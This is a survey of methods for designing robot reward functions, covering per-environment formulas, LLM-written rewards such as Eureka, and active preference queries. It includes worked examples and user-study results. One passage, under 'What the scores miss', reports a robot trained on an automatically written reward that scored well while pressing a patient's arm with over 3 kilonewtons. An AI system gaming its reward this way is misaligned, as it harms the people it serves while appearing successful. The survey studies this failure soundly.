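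A designer might write a laptop weight of 1 for the coffee robot's first desk and 5 for its second. The numbers differ, but they are compatible as evidence about the intended weight. The first implies that it lies between 0.71 and 7, and the second, which produces the detour, implies that it is above 2, so any weight between 2 and 7 is consistent with both.

The researchers tested the method with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the first study, 30 participants used sliders to set rewards for five grid maps. In the second, 60 participants set weights for a simulated seven-joint arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The four weights covered distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Every participant tried both approaches. Across the two studies, writing separate formulas took 51.4 percent less time on average, and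 participants found it easier. It also led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by not taking the best trajectory.

Ratner and colleagues applied the same statistical inference to the single formulas to check whether some of this benefit came from the inference instead of the separate formulas. The separate formulas still did significantly better.

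Further experiments used grid maps and five types of terrain. Separate formulas helped most when each map contained three or four of the types. The two methods performed about the same when every map contained all five, where a designer has to balance everything at once anyway, and when each map contained only two, where the trade-offs are trivial. Separate formulas saved a significant amount of time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

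A more important limitation is that participants did not have to decide what they wanted. The screen showed them the ideal trajectory, computed from a hidden ground-truth reward, and they adjusted the sliders until the robot reproduced it. This setup made the results easy to score but tested only whether people can translate a known motion into weights.

### Finding the environments where a formula fails

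Designers who write a separate formula for each environment still have to pick the environments. For a self-driving car, there may be millions of recorded traffic situations, most of which would reveal nothing new about the reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that picks them. It starts from the posterior over intended weights and proposes the environment with the highest information gain, meaning the one where the designer's next formula should reduce the uncertainty most. If the coffee robot's intended weight could be either 1 or 6, the original desk is useless because both weights lead to B, whereas the desk with the moved laptop is useful because they lead to different motions there.

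He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones, with six features in its reward. They compared the situations the program chose with random ones and with the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the program's choices led to significantly lower regret than either.

The researchers then recruited 14 robotics experts. The experts had ten minutes to learn the features and designed rewards over four rounds, stating their own preferences instead of copying a given trajectory. There was no ground-truth reward for comparison, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, including rules against colliding, leaving the road and stopping. The rewards designed on the program's choices led to the fewest violations on average. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and came from the researchers' own institution,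 and the seven rules cover only part of good driving.

Some of the useful situations looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. In others, it narrowly avoided a collision. The experts rated its behaviour in these cases as poor, but it broke none of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would have missed them. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the program has to plan a trajectory for every sampled set of weights in every candidate environment. It also needs a simulator that can produce realistic situations.

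### Scoring a formula against a person's ranking

Designers usually judge a reward by training a program on it and watching the result, which is slow and, as Booth and colleagues found, can fit the reward to one algorithm. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a check that needs no training. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward ranks the same ones by their total score, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

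σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward as in the person's ranking, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Their example is a driving reward that gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks that driver above a parked car, while most people would rank the parked car higher. The reward agrees with most people on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The coefficient doesn't account for how serious a disagreement is, so a reward that misranked two nearly identical safe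 trips could also get 0.67.

The coefficient stays the same when a designer multiplies the reward by a positive number. Adding the safe, potential-based hints of Ng and colleagues doesn't change it either, as long as the trajectories in each pair begin in the same way. In the Hungry Thirsty grid task, 12 well-chosen trajectories gave nearly the same ordering of rewards as 1,200, so a person need not spend long ranking trajectories.

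Eleven practitioners used the coefficient to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for that task. They picked the reward that trained the better agent 65 percent of the time when they saw only the formulas, and 93 percent of the time with the coefficient. Their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's own measure of success, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better. The study therefore shows that practitioners can make good use of an accurate ranking, but it did not test whether a real expert would provide one. Muslimani and colleagues warn that a ranking that misstates the expert's views could mislead the designer.

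The Lunar Lander study of January 2026 was a harder test, because participants had to set eight weights and the expert's preferences came from a person, one of the researchers. Six participants saw the coefficient, and their landers reached the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the five who did not see it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with groups this small, one or two unusually good or bad designers could change it a lot. Tuning was still laborious for those who saw the coefficient, who made an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 for the others.

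Muslimani and colleagues then automated the tuning. They replaced the count of agreements with a smooth function, which let a program adjust the weights step by step to fit the expert's choices between 148 pairs of clips. Landers trained with these weights reached the pad in 70 percent of attempts, about as often as those trained with weights that people had tuned using the coefficient. Landers trained with the simulator's own reward, which its developers had tuned, reached the pad every time.

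### Language models that write and revise the formula

Language models can do the writing as well. In Eureka, the system that established the usual procedure, GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulator, but not the existing reward. It then works in rounds:

1. The model writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
2. A learning program trains on each of them in simulation.
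3. A separate task score, such as the share of successful attempts, ranks the results.
4. The model receives the best reward with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each for every task, so the system tried up to 400 formulas per task. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. The summary in the last step matters because a score alone does not show which term caused a failure. Without the summary, performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

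Researchers call this loop iterative reward design and use it to search for a formula that scores well. It shares the abbreviation IRD with inverse reward design, a different method for inferring what someone meant by a formula.

Later work has mostly changed the feedback. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that first attempts often contain mistakes about what the simulator's variables or functions mean, so they treat reward writing as debugging. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) argue that a success rate reveals little about how the robot behaved. Their system uses a model that can interpret images to rate the robot's behavior on each part of the task.

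It was hard to tell which of these changes helped because each paper used its own tasks and models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, introduced a benchmark called BIRD and used it to compare six methods on 21 simulated tasks, with the same language model writing all the reward formulas. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate formulas instead of only the best one, came first on three of the four sets of tasks. None of the other five methods was consistently better than the rest.

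The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the trained program that scored highest under its own reward
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking formulas by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

With a few simple choices added, two versions of Lee and colleagues' method ranked first and second overall. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. The formulas also generally did not move closer to the benchmarks' own rewards, and their closeness to those rewards was almost unrelated to how well the robot performed.

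### What the scores miss

The same researchers checked whether a high benchmark score meant that the robot had done what people wanted. Two of them watched 257 clips and rated how fully the robot had completed each task. The table compares their ratings with the scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With a rank correlation of 1, ratings and scores would rank the clips in the same order.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Rank correlation | Average score | Average human rating |
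|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Simple arm tasks, such as opening a drawer | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Basic movement and balance | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | Care of a patient | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | Walking and crawling | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations have different causes. On HumanoidBench, the raters were harsher than the score, which rewarded upright forward movement that they did not consider walking. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the score, because the arm seemed to be in the right place and the video did not show whether the tool touched the patient properly. The Assistax score may often have been more accurate than the ratings.

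These figures are rough. Both raters were study authors who knew the tasks and the purpose of the ratings, though not which method had produced each clip. Only 24 clips received completion ratings from both. The uncertainty range for Assistax is 0 to 0.76, so the true correlation there could be as high as on Meta-World.

The scratching robot that pressed on a patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons is the clearest example of the danger of relying on either source alone. The robot was trained with a reward from this automated loop, and despite its high score, it did poorly on a separate reward that Assistax provides for human preferences. A person watching the video could easily miss the force, and so could an AI judge working from the same images. The AI judge in the study was also least accurate on the highest-scoring robots, where its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with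 0.23 for the human raters.

Automation can therefore do much of the writing and tuning, but it needs a target, which someone had supplied in nearly all these studies. Ratner and colleagues' participants could see the ideal trajectory, the practitioners had an expert's preferences, and Eureka was given a task score. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the score with a person's written comments while a simulated humanoid learned to run. The resulting robot was slightly slower but steadier, and a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the one Eureka had optimised for the task score.

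## Learning a cost function from choices between trajectories

By choosing between trajectories, the person who will live with the robot can supply the target that the tools for writing formulas need.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program generate its own questions, choosing each one by how much the answer should narrow down the weights. Researchers call this active preference learning and each question a preference query.

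### The query loop

The robot starts with a list of features and a probability for every possible set of weights, often the same for all of them. It then works through these steps:

1. Sample some sets of weights, for example 100, from the current posterior, using a random walk that visits probable weights more often.
2. Generate candidate trajectories.
3. Score pairs of candidates by how useful the person's choice between them should be, and pick the best pair.
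4. Show the pair and record the choice.
5. Update the posterior with Bayes' rule.
6. Stop if further questions are not worth asking. Otherwise, sample again.

Take the coffee robot again, with β = 5 and three laptop weights that are equally likely at the start: 0.5, 1 and 10. The direct route A is cheapest at a weight of 0.5, the detour B at 1 and the wide detour C at 10. The robot asks about A and B, and the person picks B. Under the noisy choice model, the probability of that answer is

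P(B over A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [C(A) − C(B)]))

At a weight of 1, A has a cost of 1.8 and B has a cost of 1.6, so the probability of choosing B is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. At 0.5, B's cost is 0.15 higher than A's and the probability is 0.32. At 10, B's cost is so much lower that the probability is practically 1. The three probabilities add up to 2.05, and dividing each by this total gives the new posterior.

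| | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of A / B / C | 1.40 / 1.55 / 2.20 | 1.80 / 1.60 / 2.20 | 9.00 / 2.50 / 2.20 |
| Probability at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of answering "B over A" | 0.32 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Probability after "B over A" | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Chance of answering "B over C" | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Probability after both answers | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

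The robot then asks about B and C, and the person picks B again. The products are 0.16 × 0.96 = 0.15, 0.36 × 0.95 = 0.34 and 0.49 × 0.18 = 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.58, gives the last row. The weight of 10 was the most likely after one answer and is now the least likely.

### Which pair to show

The robot could also have asked about A and C, and it needs a rule for choosing. Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal. If all the possible weights form a region, each answer cuts away the part that it makes improbable, and the rule looks for the question that should remove the most. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as

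Q* = arg max E_q E_w [1 − P(q | Q, w)]

where Q is the question, q is the answer, and the averages run over the answers the robot expects and the weights it considers possible. For a pair of trajectories this comes to 2p(1 − p), where p is the average probability that the person picks a particular one of the two. The score is highest at p = ½, when the robot cannot predict the answer.

A pair of trajectories can have p = ½ for two reasons. Half the plausible weights may strongly favour one trajectory and half the other, which makes a good question, or the trajectories may be so alike that anyone would have to choose at random. Volume removal gives both cases the same score, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical trajectories always reaches the maximum. In their example, a robot must learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Halving the range means asking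 whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which are too close to tell apart.

They propose choosing questions by information gain instead:

Q* = arg max [ H(q | Q) − E_w H(q | Q, w) ]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain answer. H(q | Q) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The term after the minus sign is the person's uncertainty when answering, averaged over the possible weights. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person is sure of. The difference equals the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the weights.

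The table scores the coffee robot's possible opening questions under both rules.

| Question | Volume removal | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| B or C | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| A or C | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| B or an exact copy of B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Volume removal ranks the useless question highest, while information gain ranks it lowest and selects "A or C" as the first question. Someone with a weight of 1 would probably answer "A over C", which nearly rules out the weight of 10. If the robot then asks about A and B and the answer is "B over A", the posterior probabilities of the three weights are 0.33, 0.67 and 0. The correct weight therefore has a probability of 0.67 after two answers, compared with 0.59 after two answers in the earlier example.

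Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search is difficult, so an optimiser usually settles on a more useful pair before it finds the trivial one. Information gain takes about the same amount of computation. Both rules look only one question ahead. Even so, with a fixed set of possible questions, asking three times as many questions this way as in the best possible series yields at least 95 percent of that series' information.

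In simulations of four tasks, with 100 randomly drawn sets of true weights, learning was faster with information gain on all of them. The researchers then tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants used two simulations, a car on a road and a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 watched a real Fetch robot reach among obstacles. They answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which. They rated the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. Volume removal produced significantly more pairs that people could not tell apart in both simulations.

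At the end of the simulated tasks, participants compared the best trajectories under each set of learned weights and significantly preferred the one based on weights learned with information gain. This result matters more than the ease ratings because it concerns what the robot learned. The researchers skipped this comparison for the Fetch robot because planning the final trajectories would have taken too long. Participants had ranked the features by importance beforehand to help them answer consistently, so people who skip this step may answer less reliably.

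Information gain depends on the assumed model of how people choose. In the standard model, a larger difference in cost always makes the choice easier, which is why A or C scored so well. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people also answer unreliably when two options are too different to compare, as a short, risky route and a long, safe one might be. If they are right, the standard calculation overrates questions like A or C. In their model, a person's judgement of an option gets noisier the further that option is from the person's ideal, so the best pair is a moderate distance apart. The two options in that pair lie on either side of the current estimate of the ideal, along the direction of greatest uncertainty. A program can therefore construct the question directly instead of scoring thousands of candidates.

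*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) also uses answers to rule out possible reward functions, but processes them in batches so that a few wrong answers do less damage.

### When to stop asking

Because every question takes up someone's time, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain. They prove that the robot should stop asking exactly when every remaining question's information gain is smaller than its penalty. The proof relies on overlap between answers, which means that several questions together never yield more information than the sum of what each would yield alone.

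Suppose the coffee robot asks its owner a question only if it expects to gain more than 0.2 bits of information. The robot asks about A and C, and the owner picks A. The best remaining question, A or B, would gain about an eighth of a bit, so the robot stops asking. It still can't tell a weight of 0.5 from a weight of 1, but taking the wrong one of the two routes would add at most 0.2 to the cost of the trip.

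Someone has to decide how much information a question must yield to justify the time it takes, and there is no obvious way to convert bits into minutes. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues tuned this threshold on 100 artificial users so that the robot would stop asking questions once its learning had levelled off.

Gaining bits also doesn't guarantee a better route. In the first version of the example, the average laptop weight was 3.8 before any question and 2.3 after two answers, and a planner that uses the average takes B both times. The robot can instead choose questions by regret, the extra cost of acting on the wrong weights. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) report in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* that an earlier method of this kind found the best trajectory with fewer questions than the leading method for learning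 the whole reward. The method needs a fast planner, though, because it has to find the best trajectory for any set of weights.

People also spend time waiting for the next question, and some of Palan and colleagues' participants complained about this. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik and Sadigh, 2024) shortens the wait by generating several questions at once. Because the highest-scoring questions may be near copies of one another, the method selects batches with determinantal point processes, which are probability models that favour varied sets. However, it cannot use the answer to one question to choose another in the same batch.

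### Where the trajectories come from

The coffee example has three routes, but a real arm or car has infinitely many, and a selection rule can only choose among routes a program has generated. Sadigh and colleagues instead searched the continuous space of trajectories directly. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the test, which used a simulated car with five features: distance from the edges of the road, keeping to its lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. The measure of success was alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true ones, which is 0 for the initial guess and 1 for a perfect match.

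The direct search reached significantly better alignment than a search through a fixed set of questions. It also beat a version that drew two sets of weights at random from the posterior and showed the best trajectory for each. The advantage over the fixed set disappeared when the questions no longer had to correspond to trajectories the car could drive. Sadigh concludes that generating questions from scratch helps because the space of possible motions is too large for a fixed set to cover.

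However, a direct search can get stuck on poor questions. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues instead used a pool of 500,000 trajectory pairs made from random actions. Scoring a ready-made pool is fast, but random motions may not reach the goal.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) returns to drawing weights from the posterior, but samples many sets and keeps only the most varied. It plans the best trajectory for each set, so the person sees only trajectories that somebody could plausibly want, and asks about the pair with the highest information gain.

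On a single desk, this can leave no useful question to ask. For example, laptop weights of 1 and 6 both lead to B on the original desk. Once the laptop has moved, they lead to different routes, and with β = 5 a choice between those routes provides about 0.62 bits of information. CRED therefore designs the scene as well as the trajectories. It varies the positions of objects on a table, or the surfaces of the roads on a map, and looks for the best question in each scene. It chooses which scene to try next using Bayesian optimization, a search method for quantities that are slow to compute. The scenes are simulated, so nobody has to rearrange real objects. He and Dragan's program for designers chose environments for the same reason, but designers had to provide a new formula each time, whereas CRED's users choose between trajectories.

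Tung and colleagues tested CRED in a study with 25 people, who answered six questions per task. The tabletop task was to carry a cup without passing over electronics, and the navigation task was to deliver food without crossing asphalt roads. They compared CRED with random trajectories in random scenes, and with variations on the best trajectory under the current posterior mean. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the learned reward and the ground-truth reward over a range of feature values.

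| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories and scenes | Variations on the current best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The differences in accuracy were all statistically significant except the tabletop one, despite its size (0.97 versus 0.75). The experimenters told participants what to prefer so that there would be a known preference to score against. The study therefore shows that six choices can convey a clear preference, which may be easier than conveying a vague one of one's own. A high correlation over feature values also doesn't guarantee that the planner will pick the right route, since a small error can matter near a threshold.

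In simulations, learning became slower or less accurate when the researchers removed the scene design or replaced the trajectories for varied weights with variations on the current best trajectory. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the program must run a separate search for trajectories in every scene it considers.

### Richer answers

Someone with a laptop weight of 0.7 finds A and B almost equally good, and an interface with two buttons forces them to guess. Bıyık and colleagues add a third answer, "about equal", with a parameter δ for the smallest difference that a person notices:

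P(about equal) = (e^{2δ} − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of a definite choice, which are lower than before because the difference now has to overcome δ. With δ = 1 and the coffee robot's three original weights, the probability of "about equal" for A and B is 0.41 at a weight of 0.5, 0.38 at a weight of 1 and practically 0 at a weight of 10. After one such answer, the probabilities of the three weights are 0.52, 0.48 and practically 0. An answer that picks neither trajectory therefore effectively rules out the weight of 10, which "B over A" had made the most likely. In simulations, offering the "about equal" option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning, but the user study did not include it.

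Ranking several trajectories takes more work at once than comparing two. The usual model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of all the options, then the best of the rest, and so on. If the coffee robot's owner ranks the routes B, A, C, the posterior goes from equal probabilities to 0.33, 0.67 and 0 in one step, the same result as after the two best-chosen comparisons.

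A slider lets people show how strongly they prefer one trajectory. B's cost is lower than A's by 0.2 for a person with a weight of 1 and by 6.5 for a person with a weight of 10, so both would choose B but would put the slider in different places. The robot then needs a model of how each person uses the slider, since one person's "slightly better" may be another's "much better". Nadagouda and colleagues make a similar point about labels such as "poor" and "excellent", which can speed up learning but require more thought than a simple choice.

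Palan and colleagues use demonstrations to concentrate the initial probabilities on plausible weights, so that the robot does not waste questions on implausible ones, and to guide how it generates questions. In numerical experiments, this took fewer questions than starting without demonstrations. But the person's mistakes while demonstrating also affect the initial probabilities, so *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) resets them for underspecified features, which matter to the person but which the demonstrations reveal little about.

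### Questions that show progress

Information gain favors pairs of trajectories for which the robot finds the person's choice hardest to predict, which are those its current weights rate as equal. Once those weights are nearly right, the person also finds the two trajectories about equally good, and *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that such trajectories tend to be mediocre. The person therefore keeps answering questions about mediocre motions, even though the robot's estimate is improving.

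Dennler and colleagues combine information gain with CMA-ES, a standard search method that needs only rankings, to form CMA-ES-IG. CMA-ES draws candidates from a normal distribution over the space of features. After each ranking, it moves the centre of the distribution towards the candidates the person ranked highest and widens it in directions that have led to improvement. The candidates improve over time, but many lie close to the centre and look alike. CMA-ES-IG instead draws many points, groups them into as many clusters as there are options to show, and presents the centre of each cluster. This keeps the options distinct without the computationally demanding search for the most informative set. Each ranking updates both the distribution and the posterior over the weights.

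Each of 100 simulated users completed 30 rankings of four trajectories. The table shows alignment averaged over the whole session, so a method that learns early scores higher.

| Number of features | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| CMA-ES | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Information gain | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Information gain learns the weights more accurately than CMA-ES-IG when there are few features, but CMA-ES-IG does better with 16 or more. No method does well with 32. The two methods differ much more in computation time. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG generated a question in about 5 milliseconds, while information gain took over 6 seconds. CMA-ES-IG also showed better trajectories on average than information gain for every number of features.

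Fourteen people then taught a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and a small tabletop robot to express happiness, sadness and anger, by ranking three motions at a time. When they ordered the methods from worst (0) to best (2), CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63. Participants found CMA-ES-IG significantly more responsive to their input than either alternative, and significantly easier to use than CMA-ES. It was not significantly easier to use than information gain, which fits the idea that distinct options make ranking easy.

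The participants were a small group from a university, and the researchers had to pool the two kinds of task to get enough data. They measured the participants' impressions because their true preferences were unknown. For a robot with four features, choosing between information gain and CMA-ES-IG involves a trade-off, because information gain learned the weights somewhat better in simulation but people liked it least. CMA-ES-IG also relied on a set of ready-made motions, such as 1,000 handovers for the arm, and Dennler and colleagues note that such sets often take a lot of resources to build.

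### One bit at a time, about known features

Each choice gives at most one bit of information, however well the program picks the pairs, so ten flawless answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. A robot with four weights and ten possible values for each has 10,000 combinations and would need at least 14 answers to identify the right one. Real answers carry less than a full bit. The coffee robot's best opening question yielded 0.74 bits, and its second yielded only an eighth of a bit.

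So few questions are realistic only because the formula is simple. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues note that neural network rewards typically need tens of thousands of choices. As a compromise, they use a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model based on the assumption that similar trajectories have similar rewards. They tested it on a robot that plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount. A linear reward would need several features, such as the distance to each target, to express every possible ranking of the targets. The Gaussian process needs only two, the speed and angle of the shot, but it is practical only when the number of features is small.

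*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) adapts the query loop to neural networks. The method first trains a network on a few answers and records how its parameters move during training. It then finds the few directions that account for most of this movement, and afterward tracks probabilities only for positions along those directions. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking uncertain quantities, updates the probabilities after each answer.

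A more flexible formula does not help if the robot lacks the right features. In Sadigh's usability study, each person answered ten questions to adjust an initial set of driving weights. People preferred the resulting drive to drives with altered weights, but most ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh suspects that the five features and the simulator were too limited to express how the participants differed.

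The robot can also attribute a choice to the wrong feature. Suppose the coffee robot's owner picks B over A because the cup stays level on that route. The robot's cost function includes only length and closeness to the laptop, so the robot raises the laptop weight, and no further choice can reveal the real reason. Wilde and colleagues' factory interface avoids part of this problem by letting people draw the rules they care about on a map before making any choices.

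## Drawing traffic rules on a map, then relaxing them

A factory robot that plans its own routes will take the fastest one, even if it leads through a crowded walkway. Its cost function doesn't account for which areas people use or which way the forklifts drive, and in industry trained staff usually add such rules. Between 2018 and 2020, Nils Wilde, Alexandru Blidaru, Stephen Smith and Dana Kulić at the University of Waterloo in Canada developed their map-drawing interface so that untrained people could add them. Each rule that a user draws becomes a feature in the cost function, and a program learns the feature's weight from the user's choices between paths.

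### Rules the robot always obeys

For the first version, described in *Assessing user specifications for robot task planning*, Blidaru, Smith and Kulić (2018) asked eight students to draw no-go zones and roads for a simulated warehouse robot that had to get from three starting points to three destinations. The program treated these rules as hard constraints, with no weights to learn, and deleted from the map any move that entered a no-go zone or went the wrong way down a road.

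Given the same instructions, the eight participants drew very different rules. Each drew 23 on average, covering about half the map. One participant's rules made some destinations unreachable from some starting points, which the participant did not notice. The other seven sets of rules made the robot's trips 17 percent longer on average. Participants were also poor judges of their own work. The three with the most efficient rules rated themselves 7.3 out of 10 on average, while those with less efficient rules gave themselves 8.8. Eight people are too few to say much about the ratings, but any interface that treats drawn zones as walls risks blocking a route. *MRHaD* (2025) describes a recent interface of this kind, in which the user wears a mixed-reality headset and draws restricted zones on the floor with hand gestures.

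The alternative is to let the robot break a rule but give it a penalty for doing so. *CORNAV* (2026), a navigation system for construction sites, has closed zones that count as obstacles and soft zones where each metre counts as five metres of ordinary floor. Other things being equal, the robot will go up to 40 metres out of its way to avoid crossing 10 metres of a soft zone. The designers chose the factor of five by hand and used it for every soft zone. *NORM-Nav* (2026) takes rules in ordinary language instead of a drawing, and converts rules about areas, speed and which side of an object to pass into penalties on a map. This makes rules easier to state, but the planner still needs a number for how much each one matters.

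### Weights measured in seconds

The later Waterloo versions learn that number. They represent the building as a network of points joined by short stretches called edges, each with a travel time. The cost of a path P is

C(P) = φ(P) · w + t(P)

Here t(P) is the travel time in seconds, and φ(P) lists how many edges of each rule the path uses. Travel time has no weight, so every weight in w is in seconds per edge. A weight of 6 on an avoid zone means the user would accept 6 seconds of extra travel time to keep the robot off one edge of the zone.

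In an avoid zone, every edge has a penalty. In a slow zone, two edges connect each pair of neighbouring points: a slow one with no penalty and a fast one with a penalty. A one-way road has two weights: a penalty for driving against the traffic and a bonus for driving with it. A two-way road has four weights. The bonus for an edge has to be smaller than the time it takes to drive along it. Otherwise the robot could lower its cost forever by driving in circles.

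Someone who prefers path i to path j is assumed to find its cost no higher, which means that

(φᵢ − φⱼ) · w ≤ tⱼ − tᵢ

The left side is the penalty for the extra rule-breaking on path i, and the right side is the time the path saves. Suppose a user has drawn one avoid zone, and the program offers shortcuts through it on different trips.

| Shortcut | Time saved | Answer | What follows for the weight |
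|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses 4 edges | 30 s | Accepted | 4w ≤ 30, so w is at most 7.5 |
| Crosses 5 edges | 20 s | Refused | 5w ≥ 20, so w is at least 4 |
| Crosses 2 edges | 16 s | No question needed | 2w is at most 15, so the user would accept |

The user would still need to be asked about a shortcut that crosses 2 edges and saves 10 seconds, because they would accept it if the weight were 4.5 and refuse it if the weight were 6.

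With several rules, the weights that fit all the answers form a polyhedron. *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2018) gives an example with two avoid zones and three routes. The first route takes 4 units of time and crosses both zones, the second takes 6 and crosses only zone 1, and the third takes 8 and crosses neither. If the user prefers the first route to the third, then w₁ + w₂ ≤ 4. If they also prefer the second to the first, then w₂ ≥ 2. The remaining weights (w₁, w₂) form a triangle with corners at (0, 2), (0, 4) and (2, 2).

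The second route is the best, or ties for the best, at all three corners, so it is the best everywhere in the triangle. The program can stop asking questions, even though w₁ could still be anything from 0 to 2 and w₂ anything from 2 to 4. Wilde and his co-authors call a set of weights that lead to the same best path an equivalence region. The coffee robot's laptop weights between 0.71 and 7 form one, since they all produce the detour. These regions are convex, so checking the corners is enough.

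### Which shortcut to offer

A building has many trips, so the program has to choose a trip to ask about as well as a path to offer. In the 2020 version, Wilde and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Set every penalty and bonus to its strongest value, so that the robot's first path for each trip obeys all the rules if possible.
2. Take five trips at random. For each one, find the lowest weights that fit all the answers so far, and plan a path with them.
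3. Pick the trip on which the new path saves the most time compared with the current one.
4. Show the user both paths on the map, with their travel times and the rules they break.
5. Add the answer as an inequality and keep the preferred path as the current one.
6. Stop after 20 questions, or earlier if there are no new paths to offer.

At the end, the program uses the highest weights that fit the user's answers, which keeps each rule as strict as those answers allow. In the avoid-zone example, the weight would be 7.5. The program chooses each question for the largest possible time saving rather than for information gain, so the first questions tend to compare very different paths and later ones more similar paths. The user can stop at any point because the robot can already drive the current path.

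Each answer rules out at least one equivalence region, and a network has a finite number of paths, so learning always ends if the user's answers are consistent. In the worst case, it could take as many questions as there are paths, which can be an enormous number. In simulations with 5 to 20 rules, though, it took 4 to 12 questions on average, but finding each new path took an average of 22 to 54 seconds.

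### What people did with it

In the 2020 study, 31 people drew rules for a simulated factory based on a real one. The robot carried material between places such as the loading docks, storage areas and assembly line. Each participant drew between 10 and 38 rules, then chose between paths up to 20 times.

All but one of them accepted at least one path that broke their own rules, and they chose the alternative in 44 percent of the interactions. The table shows how these choices changed the robot's behaviour.

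| Average over participants | Rules as drawn | After the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time, relative to having no rules | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Entropy, relative to having no rules | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The rules as drawn made trips 81 percent longer than they would have been without rules, and the relaxed rules made them 55 percent longer. The standard deviation of the ratio between trip length with and without rules fell from 0.43 to 0.22, because relaxing the rules helped most where they had slowed the robot most. This is partly expected, since rules that hardly slow the robot leave little room for improvement. The 10 participants who had used the system before saw smaller improvements than the 21 newcomers.

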